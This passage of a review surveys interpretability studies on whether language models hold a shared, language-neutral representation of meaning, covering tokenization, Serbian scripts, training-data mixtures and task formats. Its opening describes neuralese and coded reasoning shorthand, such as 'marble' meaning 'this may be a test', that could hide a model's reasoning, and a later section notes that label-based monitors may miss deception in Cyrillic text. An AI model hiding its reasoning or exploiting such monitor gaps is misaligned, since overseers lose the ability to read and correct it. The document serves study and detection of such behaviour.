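Choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens conveys at most about 15.6 bits, whereas a hidden state of 1,600 16-bit numbers takes up 25,600 bits. With neuralese, the system would pass the whole hidden state back as the next input, and the model could reason for many steps without writing anything. Researchers have built experimental models along these lines, according to the Quanta Magazine article on sidestepping language. The studies in this section concern hidden states within ordinary models and don't show that those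 models reason in neuralese. To find out whether neuralese is a language, researchers would have to test its vectors for parts, roles and rules, as with any other hidden state.

Private shorthand, by contrast, consists of ordinary tokens. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can change what happens inside them. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on maths problems if it could write down the steps than if it had to answer at once. But training that rewards only the final answer does not require those steps to stay readable. A model might shorten "check the boundary case again" to "bdry again", or come to use "marble" to mean "this may be a test".

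Such words are visible in the text, and only their meaning is hidden. Researchers can therefore look for shorthand without opening up the model, by replacing the odd phrases with plain paraphrases and letting the model continue. If its answers get worse, the paraphrases may have lost something that the original wording contributed, or the model may just work better with its own phrasing.

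## Meaning and tokenization

A simple argument against any hidden language of meanings starts from the fact that a language model receives and produces only tokens. Its hidden states must therefore carry information about how the tokenizer split the text, and nobody can separate the text's meaning from that split.

The premise is true, but the next step doesn't follow. A calculator that accepts both "1000" and "1,000" receives two different strings and can still store the same number for both. A language model could do something similar with two ways of cutting a word. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, call this property tokenization invariance. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are two token sequences that spell the same text, and $f$ is whatever the model computes from them, invariance means that

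$$f(t_1) \approx f(t_2).$$

Here $f$ can be a hidden state or the final answer, so a model may have the property at some layers but not others.

The last step of the argument also has a gap, because a state could hold the meaning in one part and a record of the tokens in another, much as it seems to hold a concept and a language separately. The argument succeeds only where splitting the same text into different tokens changes the part that holds the meaning.

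### How a model reassembles a split word

A tokenizer may split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian". In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that responded to the whole word, according to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025). They introduced the term "de-tokenization" for the way early layers combine such pieces into one representation.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this on a large scale. They took words that have a token of their own, such as "cats", and fed them to Llama 2 7B in pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the state at the last piece was more similar to the input vector for "cats" than to that of any other token. More than 80 percent of the words passed this test about halfway through the network, and 93.2 percent passed it in at least one layer.

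Words split into several tokens are harder to test because they have no single input vector to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues took the model's state at the last token of such a word, put it into a new prompt in place of a word, and asked the model to repeat that word. With states from the best layers, the model wrote out the full word 64 percent of the time, though it had never received such a vector as input. They concluded that the model has an "inner lexicon" larger than its vocabulary. The lexicon may have gaps, since 22.6 percent of the words could not be recovered from any layer, but the method may have caused some of those failures.

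*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) shows that in the early layers, the state at the last piece of a split word loses information about the pieces before it. At least at this position, then, the model discards part of the record that the argument requires it to carry. The earlier pieces still have their own vectors, which later positions can use.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the mechanism by comparing pairs of split words that share one piece. Llama 2 7B reassembles "po|or" well and "err|or" badly, although both end in "or". When the researchers copied only the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the resulting state moved towards "poor". Across thousands of such pairs, this closed 53 percent of the gap between the two runs.

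Other pairs share the first piece, such as "fo|lder", which works, and "fo|od", which doesn't. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's MLP closed 53 percent. So attention carries over a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models tested, within the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers.

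When a model fails to reassemble a split word, it can lose the word's meaning. If "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 continues much as it would after the whole word, for example with "technology". If it is split into "advance" and "d", the model continues with "raft" or "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter ranked their splits by how closely the late state matched that of the intact word. The model's first choice for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78 percent of the time in the best-matching fifth of splits and 24 percent of the time in the worst.

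These splits are artificial. The method needs an intact version for comparison, so it can't be used on rare words and names, which tokenizers actually split.

### One language in two scripts

Splitting text into different tokens doesn't change its letters. Serbian allows a stronger test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without loss. "The dog bit the man" is "Pas je ujeo čoveka" or "Пас је ујео човека". Both versions have the same wording and meaning but different tokens.

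*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026) used this to test five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The test used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each text, then calculated how much these features overlapped between texts. The table gives the averages over three or four layers per model, with a range where there were two comparisons of the same kind.

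| Model | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.41–0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.24–0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.21 |

Karne's main conclusion is that a change of script alters the features less than a paraphrase does. This holds for the three larger models, but in the 1B model the two changes have about the same effect, and in the smallest model a change of script alters the features more. As the models grow, the features for the two scripts become more alike, while those for unrelated sentences become less alike.

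A model might have learned to match the two versions of a sentence because it saw both in training, for example on a news site that publishes in both scripts. Karne therefore also compared the original in one script with the paraphrase in the other, a pair unlikely to occur together. The overlap still averaged 0.47, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

According to the paper, the two scripts share no tokens, but punctuation is presumably an exception. If two sentences both end in a full stop, the test compares states at the same token, which would raise the overlap. This would also happen with unrelated sentences, so the difference from the last column is more informative than the overlap itself.

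### Script, wording and language compared

The earlier study used only thirty machine-translated sentences. A larger study in June, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, and native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. The main model was Gemma-3-27B, this time with every layer included.

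| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| All three | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All three, and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

A calculation by hand makes these numbers easier to read. In a middle layer, a text activated about 22 features on average. Suppose that a Serbian sentence activates 22 features in Latin script and 23 in Cyrillic, and that 19 of them are the same. The overlap is

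$$J = \frac{19}{22 + 23 - 19} = \frac{19}{26} \approx 0.73.$$

In this example, the change of script removes only 3 of the original 22 features, though an overlap of 0.73 may sound as if a quarter of them had disappeared. With 15 features in common, the overlap would be 15/30, or 0.50, the average for Serbian and Russian.

The comparison between script and wording isn't quite fair, because Karne measured script in Serbian and wording in English. The March study compared both within Serbian, and they ranked in the same order in its larger models.

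Karne also checked whether tokenization explains the remaining differences between the scripts. The same sentence takes 45.0 tokens on average in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin script. Sentences with a larger difference in token count tended to have lower overlap, but the correlation was only −0.172, so this difference accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in overlap.

This check covers only the number of tokens. It can't show whether it matters which tokens they are or where the text is split, because the two versions of a sentence always differ in both. The overlap itself is better evidence, since most of the features stay the same even though almost every token changes.

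### Labels that fail in Cyrillic

An SAE can have thousands of features, so researchers usually have another language model write a short label for each, such as "Olympic athletes". The June study tested whether such labels remain accurate when the script or language changes.

Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. If a feature's label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often the features were inactive on those versions, in one early and one late layer of the model's 62.

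| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, so these figures exaggerate the gap between them and Serbian. But it doesn't favour either Serbian script. At layer 16 the features miss the two scripts about equally often, while at layer 53 they miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

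In the late layers, even a feature for content depends partly on the script. Karne notes that a more general feature may be active instead, so some of the meaning may survive. This is still a problem for anyone who uses labels to monitor a model, because a feature labelled "deception" might miss deception in Cyrillic text, and nobody could tell that from the label.

### Units that respond to a script

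In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the Serbian results. They converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and gave both versions to Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Then they looked for units (neurons or SAE features) that are active mainly for one language. The overlap between the units for the original and converted text was typically below 0.3. The converted text shared almost none of these units with English, so Latin letters alone didn't make the models treat Hindi like English.

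The two results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Verma and colleagues counted only units that respond to one language much more than to others, which excludes a feature for "dog" that is active in every language. Karne counted every active feature. A unit that distinguishes Hindi from other languages would be expected to do so partly by Hindi's letters. Hindi that a program has converted to Latin letters may also be less common in a model's training data than either form of Serbian.

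Some of these units also influence what the model writes. When Verma and colleagues set the neurons tied to Hindi in its own script to their average values on English text, Llama-3.2-1B tended to switch to fluent English. So traces of the script persist in the network, but many seem to record the text's language rather than its meaning.

### When the tokenizer cuts a word in an unusual place

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, although its vocabulary allows many other splits. For example, it might treat "cat" as one token, even though the tokens "c" and "at" spell the same word. Researchers call these alternatives non-canonical tokenizations. They are the most direct test of whether the split affects a model's behavior, because the text stays the same.

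*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three models on such input across 20 benchmarks. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept.

| Model | Random splits | One character at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These models had all been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without it, models responded to input split into single characters with garbled text, such as "I aam glade tio hear". But they retained the input's meaning. When asked to repeat an oddly split word, Llama 3.1 succeeded 90.8 percent of the time without post-training and 92.0 percent with it.

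Both versions did little better than chance on a different test, in which they had to pick the misspelled word from a pair where the other word was correct but oddly split. Zheng and colleagues infer that the models treat an odd split as a spelling mistake. A plain text predictor imitates the mistakes, while an assistant has learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like. If so, the state would hold the word's intact meaning along with a sign that something about its form is wrong.

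Numbers are the best case for the original argument, because the way they are cut affects how well the model can calculate with them, not just how they look. Llama 3.1 normally groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100|000|0". Grouping them from the right, as in "1|000|000", raised its accuracy on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. The last piece then always stands for the ones, tens and hundreds, the piece before it for thousands, and so on. In the normal grouping, the value of each piece depends on how many digits follow it.

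Unusual token splits reduce performance more in languages other than English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8 percent of its performance on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4 percent and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9 percent. The loss tended to be larger in languages whose text the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when they used only splits of nearly the same length as the normal one, so longer input isn't the main cause.

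Further training did little to close the gap between normal and random token splits. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on English questions in up to 30 versions each, most with unusual splits. In the best case, accuracy on a multiple-choice science test rose by about three points for both normal and random splits. The relative loss from random splits was 8.6 percent, compared with 8.5 percent before the training.

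### Where in the network the argument holds

At the input, the argument holds completely, because the tokens "cats" and "ca" have different vectors. The early layers then remove much of this difference. In the June study, the overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase fell in the first layer or two, peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and then declined. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, paragraphs and their translations also shared the most features in the middle layers.

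The argument becomes stronger again near the output. A model needs a Cyrillic token to continue a Cyrillic sentence, so its last states can't be neutral between the scripts. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts stayed high through most of the network and fell sharply just before the end. This mainly ties the last states to the tokens the model is about to write, which can differ from how the prompt was tokenized. For example, Zheng and colleagues' assistant models generally wrote normal tokens even when the prompt was split into single characters.

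However, the way a prompt is split into tokens still has some effect on the last layer. Ghosh and Jyothi used that layer's state at the final token to find a sentence's translation among other sentences, and unusual splits made this less accurate.

In the middle layers, splitting text into different tokens does not generally change its meaning. It does when the model fails to reassemble the pieces, as with "advance|d", or when the pieces have values of their own, as digits do. Some tools can make these layers look more dependent on tokens than they are. For example, the Jacobian lens has directions only for single tokens, regardless of what the state represents.

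Neither Serbian study tested whether a model can use a state from one script in place of one from the other. Researchers could test this by copying a middle-layer state from "Пас је ујео човека" ("The dog bit the man") into a run on a different sentence in Latin script, and checking whether the model's continuation fits the sentence about the dog.

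## Meaning and the training data

A language model learns what words mean from its training text, so that text could shape a hidden language more deeply than the tokenizer does. For example, a model probably has a feature for "leg before wicket" if it was trained on thousands of cricket reports, but not if it was trained on none. The amount of text on a topic may also affect how neatly the model represents it, and the mixture of languages may affect whether a concept learned in one language is available in another. If so, the "hidden language" partly reflects the training text, and removing that influence would also remove some of the meaning.

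Comparing finished models gives only weak evidence about the effect of training data. Llama 2, Aya 23 and Apertus show different amounts of English in their middle layers, but they differ in more than their data. Training several models that differ only in their data would give better evidence.

### Same design, different languages

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained four small models with GPT-2's architecture on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. In the most lopsided mixture, Arabic was 2.5 percent of about 3.6 billion tokens. All four models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language, so differences between them don't come from tokenization. A 2026 revision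 of the paper added a model trained on equal parts of the four languages other than English.

They studied the models with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and which Lindsey and colleagues had applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each layer, a cross-layer transcoder turns the vector entering the MLP into a few active features, and each feature can add to the output of that MLP and of all later ones.

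For each feature $f$, they worked out what share $p_l$ of the text sequences that activate it is in language $l$, and calculated a multilingual score, the entropy of these shares:

$$H(f) = -\sum_l p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f).$$

A feature scores 0 if only French text activates it, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if French and German activate it equally often, and $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ if all five languages activate it equally often.

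In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English produced the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6 of 12. With four languages the highest possible score is only 1.39, so the match is in the shape of the curve. Results from BLOOM had already suggested that models can share states between languages without relying on English, and the model without English is a cleaner test.

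The score doesn't measure meaning, however, so a feature for commas would score very high. Diagrams of individual prompts, like those for Haiku, are more informative. For the prompt "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", groups of middle-layer features were active in all five languages, while the features that predict prepositions and articles were mostly specific to one language. But there are only a few such diagrams, and the researchers grouped the features by hand.

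The revised paper calls the shared layers "a fundamental architectural property", but one model trained without English isn't enough to establish that. The same team also trained four-layer models on simple stories, and those didn't show the rise and fall.

Other results did depend on the mixture. The researchers gave the models the Arabic version of "The opposite of 'men' is". In most other languages, this prompt activated a group of features for men and women, but in Arabic the group was missing in the model trained on 90 percent English text. It appeared once English made up only half of the training text. Where the group was missing or weak, features that copy the word "men" seemed to dominate. When the researchers added the group and suppressed the copying features, the model gave the right answer in Arabic.

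The model could therefore use the concept even though the Arabic prompt had failed to activate it. But the team searched for edits that worked, using up to 30 times a feature's vector, and a strong enough edit towards "women" would probably produce that word whatever had caused the failure.

Balanced data reduced the differences between languages but didn't remove them. Even when Arabic and Chinese each made up a fifth of the training text, they activated the relevant features less strongly than English did. Arabic words took 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English, and the tokenizer rarely split them between meaningful parts.

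Some features depend on training in a particular language. In the balanced model, one feature linked the Arabic word "qalb" (heart) to an older sense of change. A model with no Arabic in its training data would be unlikely to connect hearts with change. The balanced model may have learned the link from spelling, since the Arabic words for the two ideas share root letters.

The revised paper also reports that more English in training brings the other languages closer to English. The overlap between features specific to English and those specific to another language supposedly rises from about 77 to 84 percent, but these figures don't fit the paper's definition of a language-specific feature. A feature counts as French only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are French, so it could count as both French and English only if exactly half were French and half were English. The overlap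 should therefore be close to zero. In a separate test, Harrasse and colleagues compared features with the output vectors of words and found no systematic preference for English words in any training mixture.

The paper's wording changed as well. In the first version, the researchers claimed "strong evidence for pivot language representations". By "pivot" they meant features that all the languages share, whereas in translation a pivot is a real language, often English, that a text passes through on its way between two others. They argued against the view that models think in English. The revision mostly uses the term "shared multilingual space", though "pivot language" remains in its introduction and one heading. The newer term fits the experiments better, because the researchers tested whether features are shared, not whether those features have a grammar.

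### Neurons that matter in every language

In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at how sharing between languages changes from one generation of models to the next. They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They treated each row or column of a model's parameter matrices as a neuron, and counted a neuron as related to a language if setting it to zero noticeably changed the output for text in that language.

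Neurons related to all six languages are called "shared". Any other neuron related to a language is called "exclusive" to that language, even if it is also related to four others. Each group made up roughly 0.3 percent of a model's neurons.

From Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose along with scores on multilingual tests. Among models of the same family and similar size, the correlation between the two averaged 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group may have only three models, and any two quantities that grow over three generations will correlate strongly.

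The researchers then deactivated whole groups of neurons and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Deactivating an equal number of random neurons had hardly any effect, while deactivating either the shared or the exclusive ones did serious damage. To compare those two groups, they divided the damage by the number of neurons:

$$\text{Imp}^\ell = \frac{\Delta\text{PPL}^\ell_{\text{shared}} \,/\, |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta\text{PPL}^\ell_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, |N^\ell_{\text{exclusive}}|}.$$

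Here $\Delta\text{PPL}^\ell$ is the rise in perplexity for language $\ell$. In the first Llama and in Qwen1.5, removing the shared neurons did about as much damage as removing the exclusive ones. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought, but their test supports a weaker conclusion. They selected the shared neurons because removing them changes the output in every language. Such neurons might support reasoning, or they might serve a more basic function, such as keeping the vectors at a workable size. The model generations also differ in more than their training data, so the growth in sharing may have other causes.

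A further experiment did change the data. The researchers continued training three Llama models on general text in several languages, updating only one group of neurons at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, updating the exclusive neurons raised maths scores in five languages other than English by an average of 4.0 points, while updating random neurons lowered them by 0.6. They suggest that an advanced model's shared neurons are already so well trained that more text improves them little. The results don't change steadily with model size, though. Updating the shared neurons brought the larger gain in the 3B model (5.7 points against 3.6), but updating the exclusive neurons did so in the 1B model (4.2 against 3.1).

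### How often a fact has to appear

A model might represent "largest city of" as one reusable relation that works for every country, or it might have memorized each city separately. A hidden language would need reusable relations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested when they form, using 24 relations between a subject and an object. For each one, they looked for a single linear map from the middle-layer state $s$ of the subject to the final state $o$ that produces the answer:

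$$o \approx W s + b.$$

For the relation between musicians and their instruments, the same $W$ and $b$ should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar". The researchers estimated the map from eight examples and then used it to edit the model. For instance, they might change the state for Miles Davis so that the model outputs "guitar" as his instrument. The relation's causality score is the share of these edits that work.

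The researchers chose models with public training data so they could count how often each subject and object appeared together. In the OLMo models, this count correlated with the causality score at 0.82. Relations typically had causality scores above 0.9 once their subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

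Stars and their constellations are an exception. The pairs appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but only 44 percent of the edits worked. A model can evidently recall facts without representing the relation linearly. Researchers who look only for linear structure will therefore find the facts that appear most often in the training data and may miss others the model can recall.

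If representations reflect the training data, it should be possible to infer some of what the data contained from them. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to use how well the linear maps work to estimate how often an object's name occurs in the training data. They trained it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, which had learned from different text. There, 65 percent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42 percent for estimates from GPT-J's answers and their probabilities, and 31 percent for always guessing the average.

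Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana was mentioned 27,094 times, but the program estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. For estimating how often a subject and object appear together, the method was also barely better than guessing the average.

All of this evidence is correlational. Relations that people write about often may also be simpler, and the researchers didn't add or remove mentions to test whether frequency is the cause.

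### Facts recalled in only one language

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed mentions of facts from the training data to test whether a model that learns a fact in English, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, can recall it in Persian. An ordinary bilingual model can't settle this, because its training data may contain the fact in both languages.

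They started with an English model of 572 million parameters and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to keep it from forgetting. They prepared the Persian text in several ways:

- *Co-occurrence removal* deletes every sentence that mentions both Einstein and Princeton.
- *Subject removal* deletes every sentence that mentions Einstein.
- *Replacement* puts neutral sentences in their place, which keep the name but give no relevant facts.
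- *Random removal*, the control, deletes a similar amount of text as subject removal but keeps every sentence about the tested facts.

For each of 500 facts, the model then had to rank the right answer above four wrong ones in Persian. If a question asks where someone with a Persian name was born and only one of the five cities is in Iran, a model can guess the answer without knowing anything else about that person. The researchers therefore also used harder wrong answers, such as other large Iranian cities.

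A large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer when all mentions of the subject were removed and the harder alternatives were used. Facts about Persian people and places, which are rare in English text, hardly transferred, but those with frequently mentioned subjects transferred at moderate rates. Oji and colleagues conclude that a fact must be common in the English data to transfer, and that even this is often not enough.

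The result counts against the idea that a model keeps its facts in one code and can reach them from any language, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored in English. After subject removal, Einstein's name never appears in Persian letters in the training data, so the model may fail to recognize it. *PolyFact* (2026) cites studies of model internals that point to failures of this kind, where the model may not convert the prompt into the shared form or may not convert the shared result into the right word. The model in the Persian experiment was also small and learned its two languages one after the other.

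Repeating a question can help distinguish missing knowledge from uncertain recall. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answers a question correctly in Hindi but often incorrectly in Hebrew. If the model cannot access in Hebrew what it learned in Hindi, its Hebrew answers should be consistently off target. If it can but is less confident, they should scatter around the right answer.

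A model's performance can vary by language even when it doesn't have to recall the content. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), five models answered questions about a passage in the prompt, and their scores still depended on the passage's language, with an overall gap of 0.078. The gap was smaller for passages the models might have memorized. The most common problem was an incomplete answer rather than an unrelated one.

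### A shared world or a shared corpus

One reply is that languages share concepts because people use them to describe the same world. Arabic and Chinese texts both describe fire as hot, for example. On this view, any sufficiently broad collection of text would lead a model to much the same concepts. The model trained without English fits this view, as do the similar circuits in separately trained English and Chinese models. But real collections of text also contain translations, copies of the same news reports and the same foreign names, and a model could learn to match languages from these.

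A shared world also doesn't explain why a relation's frequency in the training data affects how a model represents it. Every star lies in a constellation and every country has a largest city, but OLMo-7B represents the second relation much more neatly. The obvious difference is that people write more about cities than about constellations.

The reply is weaker still for concepts that depend on how people talk about them. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, each in English and Swahili. A third model judged the two completions similar in meaning in only about 44 percent of cases. For GPT-5.2, the figure was 57.0 percent for sentences about age and 31.2 percent for those about race and ethnicity. The paper attributes the difference to what people write about these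 topics in each language.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The machine-translated Swahili prompts had many errors, and the study didn't check how often two English wordings of the same prompt lead to similar completions. The models might also hold one concept and express it differently in each language. To check, the researchers applied the logit lens to a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, and found that its predictions in the two languages moved apart gradually through the layers. They took this as preliminary evidence for separate concepts, although the lens can compare only output words.

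To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the text while keeping the world it describes the same. The Persian experiment does this for individual facts. A fuller test could use an invented country that no model has read about. Researchers would write about it in French and Chinese, giving each town a different name in each language and translating no passages. Both sets of texts would describe the same map, but towns mentioned thousands of times in French would appear only a few dozen times in Chinese, and vice versa.

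Researchers could train one model on French and Chinese texts about the same towns, then check which Chinese town's internal state is most similar to that of a given French town. The closest match should be the same town if the common structure comes from the world that both sets of texts describe, or a town that the Chinese texts mention about as often if it comes from the statistics of the text. Copying the French state into a Chinese question about the town's river would show whether the model can use the match. Adding translated passages to a second version of the training text would show how much of the sharing depends on translations.

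## Meaning, style and the assistant's habits

A language model learns more from its training text than the meanings of words, such as what a multiple-choice question looks like and how a program differs from a proof. Post-training then teaches it how a helpful assistant responds. In a hidden language of meanings, all of this would be separate from content. Wording seems to be fairly separate, since an English sentence and its paraphrase had an average feature overlap of 0.63 in Karne's June study. But a paraphrase leaves the task, the layout of the text and the assistant's role unchanged, and these may be harder to separate from content.

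### One relation in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether a model represents a relation such as "is the opposite of" in the same way across question formats. They used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, cause and effect, and past tense. Each prompt gave a few example pairs and then a new word, so the model had to infer the relation. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English, answered with a letter. They tested a small and a large version of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

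The researchers built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads. *Function vectors* combine the heads that cause right answers. An intact prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", while a scrambled prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so that no relation is left to infer. The researchers ran the model on the scrambled prompt, replaced the output of one head $a$ with its average output $\bar{a}$ on intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer $y$ became:

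$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \text{scrambled},\; a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{scrambled}).$$

They averaged this effect over all relations and formats, ranked the heads by it, and added up the outputs of the top few.

*Concept vectors* combine the outputs of heads that respond similarly whenever the relation is the same. For example, four prompts might cover antonyms and synonyms, each in open and multiple-choice form. A head that tracks the relation gives similar outputs for the two antonym prompts and for the two synonym prompts, while a head that tracks the format gives similar outputs for the two open prompts. For each head, the researchers computed the similarity between every pair of prompts and correlated it with a table that has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 elsewhere. They then added the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations.

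In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors clustered by format. Vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation in open and multiple-choice form had a similarity close to zero. The concept vectors clustered by relation, though a weaker grouping by format remained, at 0.55.

This is unsurprising, since the researchers chose the concept heads for ignoring format. More surprisingly, the two methods picked almost entirely different heads, although both kinds sit in similar layers. Their top-five lists shared no heads in any of the four models, and their top-twenty lists shared at most four.

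Patching within one format might favour heads tied to that format, so the researchers also copied head outputs from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. They again found many of the function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads. Patching into multiple-choice prompts had little effect, raising the right answer's probability by 0.02 at most. But copying a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open English prompts raised that probability by up to 0.23. Two vectors with low similarity may therefore still have some of the same effects.

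### Steering the opposite of "salty"

The researchers next wrote prompts with two competing relations, for example three pairs of antonyms followed by two translations from English into French. After the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards translating it. The first piece of the French word had a probability of 49 percent, and "sweet" had 2 percent. The researchers then added an antonym vector to the state at the last position. The table gives the largest gains in percentage points:

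| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open English prompts | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open French prompts | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" and "dou" look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet", so the French function vector contained both the relation and a push towards French. The multiple-choice vector mostly reproduced the bracket before an answer letter. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, so the language part may be closer to "use a foreign language" than to "use French". Concept vectors from English prompts, by contrast, raised the probability of Spanish antonyms when the prompt called for Spanish.

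"Salty" is one example, taken at the layer where each vector worked best, but the other relations mostly followed the same pattern. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects across formats.

However, adding a concept vector did very little when the prompt contained no examples. It could strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggested but couldn't introduce a new one. Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. Concept heads may identify a relation that the function-vector heads then apply, or they may be a backup that normally plays no part. If they are a backup, the model has a format-neutral code for relations but doesn't normally compute with it, so the code isn't a language of thought in the usual sense.

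Other computations do seem to use the same parts across formats. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active on "36+59", but also in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation. The citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, so the year was 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the feature influenced the answer.

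### Prose, mathematics and code

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, looked for shared states across larger differences in form. They wrote 18 reasoning patterns, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", in English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They wrote three versions of each pattern in each form, 324 short texts in total, and ran them through five base models (models without post-training) of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

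The states at the last token reflected a text's form much more strongly than its pattern. The similarity between two texts' states correlated at 0.43 to 0.53 with whether the texts had the same form, and at only 0.10 to 0.20 with whether they expressed the same pattern. To isolate the patterns, Yuan and Su averaged each pattern's states over all forms and versions, then took the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most. Within those directions, the correlation with pattern rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the correlation with form fell to 0.12 or less.

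Some of that improvement is built in, because the researchers had chosen the directions to separate these patterns. In a fairer test, they left out half the patterns when choosing the directions. A probe trained on one form still recognized the omitted patterns in another form 29 to 36 percent of the time in the three models with published figures. The paper gives chance as 5.6 percent. If the probe chose only among the nine omitted patterns, chance would be 11 percent, and the result would still be well above it.

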